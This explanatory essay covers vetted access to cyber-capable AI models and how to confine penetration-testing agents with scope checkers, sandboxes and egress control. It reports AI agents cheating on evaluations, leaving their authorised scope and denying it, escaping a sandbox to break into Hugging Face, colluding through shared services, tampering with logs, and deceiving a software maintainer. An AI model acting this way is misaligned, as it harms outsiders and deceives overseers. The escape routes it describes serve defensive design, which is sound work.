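Anthropic's first approach was much more restrictive. On 7 April 2026 it gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, describes the aim as preparing their cyber defences. The idea was to find and fix flaws in the most critical software while few people had a model this good at exploiting them.

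In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its AI security programme. Each had to meet strict security requirements first, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Reviewers had rated over 33,000 of the flaws critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because its figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

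These numbers are impressive, but they count flaws found, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. On 8 October, when Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission, a wider effort to support defenders, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The totals also don't show whether including more partners would have done better.

### A short list or a long one

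Anthropic defended the short list by saying that nobody could yet release such a model safely. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* says a safe release would require "highly robust safeguards" against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. It was hard to make safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to block defenders. In the meantime, Anthropic gave priority to essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. It planned to offer Mythos-class abilities to many more organisations later for specific defensive tasks.

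A short list also makes vetting easier. A provider can examine 200 organisations closely, and thieves have fewer accounts to steal.

OpenAI expected many providers to soon offer models with strong cyber skills, including open models, so it reasoned that keeping one company's model from honest defenders would do little to slow attackers. It sees "a narrowing window" in which defenders can prepare, and wants to equip "trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers use AI at scale. It accepts that looser safeguards carry risks, both from misuse and from the models' own misbehaviour, but considers wide access worth them. It has backed this position with promises of $10 million in credits in February and, more recently, $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

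The two companies disagree mostly about timing. Limiting access to a short list of partners is worth excluding others if it gives critical software a few months' head start and the partners use that time to fix flaws. It does more harm than good if attackers already have comparable models.

The rise in attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre linked to cheap open models gives OpenAI's view some support, since attackers are not waiting for access to the best models. The rise is weaker evidence that every defender needed Mythos in April, because defenders can often fix the old weaknesses behind those attacks without a frontier model.

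Since then, the two companies have nearly traded approaches. Anthropic now offers its newest Mythos models to individuals who pass an identity check, while OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of customers. The reversal is only partial, because those individuals get Mythos with its offensive uses still blocked, and OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and confirm exploitable flaws. Both companies now seem to agree that verified defenders should have strong models and that the most dangerous work needs closer vetting.

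Either approach gives the providers a lot of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that security companies now compete partly on their access to models. Selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

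The US government can also restrict access. Under June's export controls, even vetted Mythos 5 users had to wait for the Commerce Department's permission to get the model back, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

### What a verified identity doesn't show

If the GTG-1002 operators had applied to one of these programmes, they would have had to support their claim to work for a security firm with a registered business, real identity documents and, for offensive work, a professional track record. Verification makes this kind of lie harder to get away with and gives the provider a person or company to hold responsible, instead of an email address that the attacker can replace in minutes.

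A well-funded state group might still gain access by working through a genuine company whose staff have genuine certificates. Most of the evidence for Red Team Access, such as credit for finding a vulnerability, also shows a firm's skill rather than its honesty.

None of the checks shows what an approved user will attack next. When an in-house red team applies to Anthropic for access, it promises that someone will authorise each test, but Anthropic hasn't seen the future targets. OpenAI similarly makes members responsible for staying within their approved scope.

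One of OpenAI's published examples shows how much depends on that trust. A user asks for a tool that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. The user doesn't say whose Mac it is or whether the owner has agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, even with Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester might need such a tool for a legitimate contract, but a thief using a Red account could send the same request.

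The thief might steal that account. Physical keys make this harder, because a fake login page can't capture anything that works on the real site. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that they also disrupt the criminal trade in compromised accounts. Yubico has an interest in making this argument because it sells such keys, but the reasoning is sound for the login itself. A key protects less once the user has signed in, since malware on the same computer may be able to use the open session. That is a good reason to require controlled devices, as Anthropic does for its two higher tiers but not for Defense Access.

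Criminals already buy ordinary access from illegal resellers, and a verified account with fewer safeguards would presumably sell for more. Both companies forbid members from passing on their access, and limiting it to named teams and approved network addresses makes it harder to share an account unnoticed. These measures don't prevent a member from entering requests on a stranger's behalf.

Dishonest employees are even harder to screen out, because their job, key and seat are all legitimate. A background check can reveal past convictions but can't predict whether someone will misuse their access. The limits of 75 and 25 users at least leave the employer and Anthropic with fewer people to watch. Anthropic also requires, by default, that its staff can review automated safety flags from members' sessions. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support such reviews, so Anthropic offers the programme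 there only to organisations with an exemption from its data storage rules.

Verification can also fail by itself. During the summer, OpenAI fixed a technical fault in its checks and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI apologised for the error but didn't say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed the checks.

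### Qualified people who can't get in

CISA, the US government's civilian cyberdefence agency, is the clearest example of a qualified defender kept waiting. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reports that the agency received full access to the model around 10 June, two months after the first Glasswing partners. Even then, the White House had not set clear rules for how CISA should use it.

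Smaller applicants have less influence. In August, someone who failed OpenAI's identity check couldn't retry or appeal. By November, OpenAI allowed another attempt in some cases, but its support staff still couldn't overturn or explain a decision. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so defenders in some regions can't join, whatever their credentials. Under Anthropic's rules, a testing firm founded six months ago needs an accreditation or a published finding to get Red Team Access, even if its staff have worked in the field for decades.

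Freelance penetration testers do the same work as the staff of a testing firm, but neither company accepts individual applicants to its offensive tier. Freelancers can join Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, which let them study malware and check reported flaws, but the safeguards will still block much of the work their clients pay for. Their other options are to set up a business and try to qualify as a firm, or to use an open model.

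## Tying an agent to authorised targets

Access to an offensive tier lets a tester's agent write exploits, but it doesn't determine whose systems the agent may attack. Before each test, the tester and client agree on a *scope*, which lists the systems, actions and dates that someone with authority has approved. The tester can paste the scope into the agent's instructions, and the agent will usually follow it.

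Agents don't always stay within the limits they are given. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its hacking evaluations. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model took an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach its goal, which didn't necessarily mean attacking the wrong system. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

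Testers can add ordinary software that compares each of the agent's actions with the scope and blocks any that fall outside it. But this only helps if the scope is genuine, so someone first has to check that the person who approved it had the right to do so.

### Proving authority over a system

A company can approve attacks on its own systems, but not on those of its suppliers or customers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* pointed out that OpenAI couldn't have authorised that attack even if it had wanted to.

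There are four common ways to show authority, and none is enough by itself.

| Proof | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The client or tester signs a document that names the systems and confirms permission | A liar can sign it, and an honest client can list a system it doesn't own |
| Control of a domain | The client puts a random code in the domain's public records or on its website | The domain may point to someone else's server |
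| Control of a cloud account | An administrator runs a command that gives the checking company limited access to the account | A thief with the administrator's login can run the command too |
| Confirmation by the owner | The checking company contacts the owner through independently sourced details and asks about this particular test | It is slow, and the person who answers may not have the authority to agree |

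Domain checks are easy to exploit because anyone can register a domain and point it at a hospital's server without the hospital's permission. The attacker passes the check because they do control the domain, and a testing tool that relies on the result then attacks the hospital. To prevent this, the checking company also has to find out who controls the server's address. Public registries list the organisation that holds each block of addresses, although for a rented server this is often the hosting company.

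A cloud account check can avoid this problem if it includes permission to list the account's machines and their current addresses. But it still proves only technical control. A junior developer may be able to run the command without the right to approve an attack on the company's shop. The sensible approach is to combine technical proof for each system with confirmation from a manager whom the checking company has contacted independently.

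The main access programmes rely mostly on applicants' statements that their tests are authorised. Anthropic accepts confirmation from in-house and government red teams themselves that each test is authorised. If a company uses outside testers, the testing firm must apply instead and, for client work, name a company officer who signs off on the service. Cloud customers run a command for Anthropic that proves they control the account in which they use Claude, but that account may be unrelated to the systems they plan to attack. The same method could prove control of a target's cloud account, so Anthropic could ask for this further proof without new technology.

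OpenAI's approach is similar. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* lists legally binding user agreements among the conditions for Daybreak, and SecurityBrief UK mentions restrictions on approved use. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that before June, approved organisations had mainly used OpenAI's cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test. The partner programme then let security vendors use the models for customers. This makes it harder for OpenAI to check that a target's owner has given permission, because OpenAI deals with the vendor and may never speak to the owner.

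Commercial testing products also depend on the client's permission. Xbow, for example, sells autonomous agents that look for security holes in its clients' systems.

A signed statement has some value even if nobody checks it, because it makes honest testers think about who owns each system and gives the provider clear grounds to ban anyone who lied. But the GTG-1002 operators were already pretending to work for security firms, so they would presumably have signed a false statement too.

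### From a document to a software check

People write scopes for other people, so a contract might cover "the customer portal and related systems" and leave the tester to ask what "related" means. Software needs an exact list, so the tester and client have to agree on names, addresses, actions and times before the test. The safest default is to refuse anything that isn't on the list.

A separate program, here called the *checker*, then handles every tool call:

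1. The agent asks to run a tool. The framework sends the request to the checker before anything runs.
2. The checker works out which system the call would contact and what it would do there. If the call gives a name, the checker looks up the address.
3. It compares the name and address with the exclusions, then with the approved targets. It also compares the action and the time with the scope.
4. If everything fits, the tool connects to the exact address that the checker looked up. A second lookup might return a different one.
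5. Otherwise, the checker blocks the call, tells the agent which rule it broke and records the refusal.

The checker must run outside the model, under an account that the agent can't use. A model reads the scope as one piece of text among many, so if a web page on the target claims that the owner has approved another server, the agent could act on that claim. A checker that only compares addresses with a fixed list doesn't process the claim. Because the agent could be misled, it also mustn't be able to edit the list or the log.

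A useful log entry for a blocked tool call contains the time, the full call, the rule that blocked it and the version of the scope in force. One refusal may only mean that the agent followed a link, but twenty attempts to reach the same server suggest that the agent is looking for a way around the rule, or that the client forgot to list the server. Either way, a person should investigate before the test continues.

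Step 2 is the hardest. A dedicated scanning tool has a field for the target, which the checker can read. But many agents can also run arbitrary commands, and a command may start a script that chooses its targets as it runs. No program can reliably predict every connection that such a script will make. The tester therefore also needs a network gateway that compares each actual connection with the same list.

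### A two-week test

Suppose a company called Example hires a tester. It approves app.example.com and a block of addresses written as 203.0.113.0/28. An address of this kind has 32 binary digits, and "/28" fixes the first 28. The remaining four can take 16 values, so the block runs from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.15. One of those addresses, 203.0.113.9, belongs to the payment host, which Example excludes. The scope might look like this:

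```
approved by:  head of IT, Example
names:        app.example.com
addresses:    203.0.113.0/28
excluded:     pay.example.com, 203.0.113.9
actions:      scan ports, test web pages, use found passwords
from:         11 January 2027, 00:00 UTC
until:        25 January 2027, 00:00 UTC
```

Most decisions are then simple, although a carelessly written checker could get several of them wrong.

| Tool call | Decision | Reason |
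|---|---|---|
| Scan 203.0.113.4 on 12 January | Allow | The address, action and date all fit |
| Scan all of 203.0.113.0/28 | Refuse | The block includes the payment host; the agent can scan the other 15 addresses |
| Open shop.example.com, which leads to 203.0.113.9 | Refuse | It is another name for the payment host |
| Open app.example.com.attacker.example | Refuse | It only begins with the approved name, and belongs to a different domain |
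| Scan 203.0.113.16 | Refuse | It is one address past the end of the block |
| Scan 203.0.113.4 on 25 January | Refuse | The test is over |

Suppose the agent opens a support page on app.example.com and the server replies with a *redirect*, an instruction to fetch a page from somewhere else, in this case a supplier's website, which is not an authorised target. Many web tools follow redirects automatically, so a checker that examines only the original call would let the agent reach that site. The checker should treat the redirect as a new request and refuse it. The agent can still report where the redirect leads.

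This is a problem if the supplier runs the login page for Example's app, because the agent can't test anything behind the login without using that page. Example could then add an exception that lets the agent sign in with a test account, as any customer would, but do nothing else on the supplier's site.

Suppose app.example.com leads to 198.51.100.20, which is outside the block and is used by a cloud company to host many customers' websites. Example has approved the name but has no right to approve an attack on the shared address. The checker should allow web requests to app.example.com and refuse port scans of the address or requests to any other site there. A firewall that filters only by address can't make this distinction, so the gateway has to read the website name inside each request, decrypting the traffic first if necessary. The tester should also limit the rate of requests, since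 overloading a shared server would affect its other customers, and check the cloud company's rules on testing.

If the name starts pointing to a new address during the test, the checker should hold further requests until Example confirms the change. Companies sometimes stop renting a cloud service but leave a name pointing to it, and another customer can then take over the destination.

Finally, the agent finds a file on the app server containing a password for a partner's system. Example's scope lets the agent use passwords it finds, but only on approved targets, so the checker should refuse the connection and the agent should report the password without trying it. Example can ask the partner whether the password still works.

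According to Axios, an agent run by Xbow made this kind of mistake in a lab test around the end of 2025, when the company forgot to switch on its guardrails. The agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to explore the target's workspace on Slack, a messaging service. It may have treated a working password as one more step towards its goal.

The password case is harder if Example hosts the partner's system on its own network, at 203.0.113.12. The checker would allow the login because the address, action and date would all match the authorisation. But Example can't necessarily consent on the partner's behalf, even if it owns the machine. The address doesn't show that the partner uses the machine, so the tester has to ask before the test whether anyone else uses the 16 addresses, and exclude 203.0.113.12 until the partner agrees.

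An agent can also reach an excluded system indirectly. Some web applications have a flaw that lets a visitor make the server fetch any address the visitor chooses. If app.example.com has this flaw, the agent can send it a permitted request that makes it contact the payment host. The gateway can't block that contact because it handles only the agent's connection to app.example.com. An agent that has broken into an approved server can also launch further attacks from there, inside Example's network. The tester's checker can search commands for the payment host's name and address, but it may miss them because an agent can write an address in many ways. Example should therefore block connections from the approved servers to the payment host during the test, if the app can run without them.

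### Training GPT-6 Cyber to stay in scope

A model that understood the purpose of a scope could avoid some of these indirect attacks without a specific rule. OpenAI tried to train such a model in GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that it released on 5 November 2026.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether the model stays in scope. The test, ExploitGym Honeypot, draws on the Hugging Face incident. The model gets a hard task in an environment where OpenAI has deliberately left the supporting services easy to break into. If the model attacks any of them, it has violated the scope.

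| Model | Safety instructions | Runs with a scope violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | None observed |

OpenAI cut the rate by a factor of almost 80, apparently without making GPT-6 Cyber overly cautious. In an early research campaign, the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated as high severity. OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, although Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did better.

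The remaining 0.07% is about one run in 1,400, so a testing firm that does 10,000 runs could expect about seven violations at the same rate. Adding the instructions brought the observed rate to zero, but confirming that such a low rate has really fallen takes many runs. A model with a true rate of 0.07% has about an even chance of completing 1,000 runs without a violation.

The test also covers only one situation that might lead a model out of scope, an easy target next to a hard one. A good score doesn't show that the model would detect that a redirect leads to a supplier, or that a partner owns the data on an approved machine.

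OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a test, also based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI later added in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

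AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which another language model simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its target by tampering with software or services that the target depends on. AISI told Astra to complete a cyber evaluation and turned off the classifiers that would normally block unsanctioned attacks. Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attacks, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

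So the same model did far better than Sol in OpenAI's test but worse in AISI's. AISI's simulations may not predict how often Astra would do this in a real job, and AISI didn't test GPT-6 Cyber, which had further training. Still, a model can evidently learn to leave easy services alone in one kind of test without learning to respect other people's systems in general.

### How the two kinds of limit fail

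Training a model to stay within authorised targets makes violations less likely, but how much less depends on the situation. A tester can't easily predict which task, wording or obstacle will lead to a violation. Long tasks seem to increase the risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a long-running model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed, and paused access while it worked on them.

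AISI had a similar experience in an evaluation that began on 25 July, for which it had built controlled networks for the agents to attack. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of testing, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models.

An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. If the list of authorised targets excludes 203.0.113.9, a working checker blocks every attempt to connect to that address. The limit fails when someone makes a mistake in the list, leaves a route that avoids the checker, or forgets to turn the checker on, as Xbow did. The agent can then use that gap repeatedly.

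The software that enforces the limit can also have flaws. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had given the models no direct internet access. But according to OpenAI, they got out by exploiting vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, then accessed other companies' systems.

These differences make a checker's failures easier to find and fix than a model's. An engineer can test every row of a scope against the checker in minutes, correct any wrong entry and confirm the fix. If a model goes outside its scope once in 1,400 runs, its developer may need thousands of runs to notice and more training to correct it, and the correction may not carry over to the next client's network. However, a well-trained model may decline to attack the partner's system at 203.0.113.12 if the login page shows the partner's name, while the checker will allow the attack.

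Instructing an agent to stay in scope and checking its calls works better than doing either alone. Suppose a model tries to leave its scope in one run in 1,000 and the checker misses one in 100 ordinary forbidden calls. If the failures were independent, one run in 100,000 would cause a violation. The actual rate is probably higher, because an agent that ignores its instructions is also more likely to look for a way around the checker.

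OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, and describes monitoring as an additional layer. That priority is reasonable for a developer, because its models work in many places where nobody has defined which targets are authorised. In a single penetration test, an enforced limit on targets should come first, because the client can check the list of targets against its own network but has no comparable way to inspect what a model learned in training.

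A dishonest operator can leave out the checker and write a false scope into the instructions, listing a victim's systems as authorised targets. A model trained to stay within the scope it receives may then attack those systems and no others. To prevent this, the provider would have to confirm the authorisation with the systems' owner before its model helped with the attack.

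## Confining what an agent can reach

A scope checker can block only the connections it detects and interprets correctly. If an agent gets around the checker, confinement limits the damage by leaving the agent very little to connect to. The agent's commands run in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the computers around it. *Egress control*, a set of rules on which outside addresses a system may connect to, governs any remaining connections.

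Confinement mostly protects the public from agents that honest organisations run, since criminals won't confine their own. The public turned out to need that protection in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all discovered that agents in their own tests had acted against real outsiders.

### Building the layers

Teams usually start by isolating the agent in a container or a virtual machine. A *container* keeps the agent's files and programs apart from everything else on a computer, but all the containers on that computer share its *kernel*, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose them all. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, which makes it harder to break out of. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made small virtual machines compulsory in the research environment where the agents had been running. Both containers and virtual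 machines keep the agent away from passwords and documents on the host computer, and the team can delete either one after each run. Virtual machines use more memory than containers, though, and someone has to copy in any files and tools the agent needs.

The framework that calls the model should stay outside the sandbox, sending commands in and taking the output back. The sandbox then needs no connection to the model's provider, so the team can block all outbound connections by default. A firewall that the agent can't change should enforce the block. It should cover the organisation's internal addresses too, because another server on the same network may have the internet access that the sandbox lacks. A complete block stops the agent from attacking strangers' systems, uploading stolen data or reading instructions that someone has planted online. It also prevents more useful work than any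 other layer, because the agent can't read online documentation, download a missing tool or look up a newly published flaw, and a penetration tester's agent can't reach the client's systems.

The team can restore the connections it needs through a *proxy*, a server that checks each request against an approved list and makes the allowed connections for the agent. Sites where anyone can post are poor candidates for the list, even if their content is useful, because an agent that can post there can also contact strangers. A proxy can reduce this risk by passing on only requests to read. OpenAI had a web cache that gave some agents controlled access to internet content. In May, agents in one research workload used it to create a repository on Hugging Face, so the cache was evidently passing on more than requests to read. The main drawback of a proxy is upkeep. Pages often load parts from addresses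 that aren't on the list, and the agent may have to wait for a person to approve a new site.

Most programs depend on *packages*, ready-made pieces of software that developers download from public registries. A *mirror* is a local copy of a registry that lets the agent install software without contacting the public version. If the team freezes the copy, it also keeps out packages that someone tampers with later. But a frozen mirror goes out of date and may lack an unusual package that the agent needs. Many mirrors therefore fetch missing packages on demand, which gives the agent access to a server connected to the internet. It is safer to download packages on one machine, check them and copy them to another that has no internet connection and doesn't accept files from agents.

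Each run should have its own credentials, which give access only to what the task requires and expire when the run is due to end. A leaked credential is then of little use, and investigators can trace each request to a particular run. The proxy can also add the credential to approved requests itself, so that the agent never sees it. OpenAI instead gave many of its agents the same credentials for the package mirror, which let them leave files for one another without exploiting any flaw. Short-lived credentials take some engineering to issue and renew, and a long task can fail partway through if one expires early.

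An agent can edit any log kept inside its sandbox, so the framework should record tool calls, and the firewall should record connections, in storage the agent can't reach. In the Hugging Face incident, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on. Separate logs don't prevent an attack, but without them investigators may never learn that one happened. These logs take up storage, and they need protection because logs of a security test can contain working passwords and attack code.

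Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. A good stop switch cuts the network connection, cancels the credentials and freezes the machine, preserving it for investigators. It must also find every copy of the agent. OpenAI began stopping the relevant tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that all work with that family of models had shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It is now developing a tool to halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. Staff may hesitate to use a stop switch because a false alarm would destroy good work. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

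Confinement hinders some jobs very little. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to look for flaws in its source code. The agent needs a copy of the code, the packages it uses and perhaps a public list of known flaws. A virtual machine with a frozen mirror of the packages and read-only access to one approved website would be enough. The agent needs no password for the live shop, and the developers can apply its patches themselves.

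### How much internet a security test needs

The choice is harder for a test of hacking ability, because real attackers have the whole internet. Evaluators can choose between three arrangements.

| | Closed practice network | Filtered connection | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Only machines built for the test | The practice machines, plus approved sites through a proxy | The practice machines and any public address |
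| What the test can measure | Attacks with the tools and information supplied | Attacks that also require some research | Attacks with everything a human intruder could use |
| What can distort the result | The agent may lack something that a real attacker could download | The list may omit a useful site | The agent may find the answers online |
| What can go wrong | A configuration mistake may connect it to the internet | An approved site or the proxy may give the agent a way out | The agent may attack real people |

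AISI gave agents open internet access in its cyber tests until the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* gives two reasons: AISI wanted to test models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and the agents needed to download tools. The first reason is serious, because if a closed test makes a model look less dangerous than it is, the provider may release it with safeguards that are too weak. The second is less convincing, since a local mirror could supply most tools.

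Open internet access can also make a test overstate a model's ability. OpenAI's agents searched the internet for solutions to their test, and a result obtained with one of those solutions would not have measured their ability to exploit a flaw. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving the agent saved copies of technical websites with the answers removed. The copies won't include everything an attacker could find, but every model will have the same information.

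Most tests should use a closed network with a well-stocked mirror by default, and a filtered connection is justified when research is part of the skill being tested. AISI's former practice is hard to defend for models this capable, and AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. A penetration test for a client always needs some connection, but the firewall can limit it to the approved targets.

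### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI expected its sandboxes to contain the agents it tested on ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must exploit flawed software to retrieve a *flag*, a hidden piece of text that proves it succeeded. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and get its software packages from a mirror hosted by OpenAI. The company had switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

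OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two ways the mirror failed: agents used it to leave messages for one another, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. An internal research model, never intended for release, was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

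The agents were looking for help with the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Many agents had already found the correct flag by cheating, but kept attacking for days because they had read that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not. Some agents recognised that the hacking was wrong and declined to take part.

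METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in a post of the same title and reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July, each in a separate sandbox. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for the whole test, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

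The separate sandboxes gave little protection because every agent could reach the same mirror. On 9 July, the block on direct connections stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the mirror, which was allowed to connect. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the route out depended on previously unknown flaws in a service meant to fetch things from the internet.

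OpenAI took nine days from the first compromise of Hugging Face to link it to its own agents, but it had missed warnings long before that. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged an agent scanning the network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and noticed the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop.
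- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the mirror offline, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
- On 19 July, a monitoring alert led staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face.

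The agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems triggered the alert on 19 July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have needed Hugging Face to identify who was responsible. The people leading the response in early July hadn't understood that the agents were communicating, so they treated the compromised mirror as an ordinary security problem. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signs should have prompted a faster response.

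OpenAI has since removed the mirror from that environment. It is putting riskier work behind two independent sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and another around the group of machines that hosts it, so a single failure shouldn't open a route out. Other controls are meant to stop an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network rules. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and it now requires live monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning during tests that involve tools.

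The changes caused major delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the latest models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It also tried a much less disruptive measure, giving the models the framework and standing instructions that they have in ChatGPT. In some tests, this made them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Evaluators should do the same where the test allows it, but with over a thousand agents running, even a low rate of compromise can produce an attack.

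California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it couldn't have predicted the particular flaws in its mirror. That argument is weaker for the period after late May, because by then its staff had seen an agent reach the internet against the rules.

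### AISI's July test

AISI ran its agents in virtual machines to protect its own systems, and the agents never tried to break out. They could reach the internet without escaping, because AISI had left the connection open. Like OpenAI, AISI had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers. It relied on the agents to attack only the practice network.

Agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the test's 122 runs, which covered seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Claude Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The tenth was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting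 harm, but admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

The open connection also partly undid the separation between runs. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. As at OpenAI, the agents could cooperate because they could all write to the same place, in this case a public website.

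The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice them until the morning of 28 July, when it saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluators began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response, but AISI was partly lucky. It caught the activity through general network monitoring because it had nothing designed to watch the test itself, and an agent that didn't use Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

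AISI found several causes besides the open connection. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going out of bounds. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because it hadn't thought models with safety training needed such instructions. Neither cause fully explains the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

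Better instructions might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

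AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by the beginning of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it had made by then: tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. The pause lasted roughly two months, a setback for a body whose job is to find out what new models can do.

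### Anthropic's tests on the live web

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder incidents. Some of the agents could use the live web, and Anthropic relied on limits in their tools, the websites' own restrictions and Claude's judgement to restrain them. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that the owner had restricted to people with a token or a paid account, and bypassed limits in its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

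Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but judged the real-world impact minimal. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms, on a Philadelphia police site, to submit a false tip about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October.

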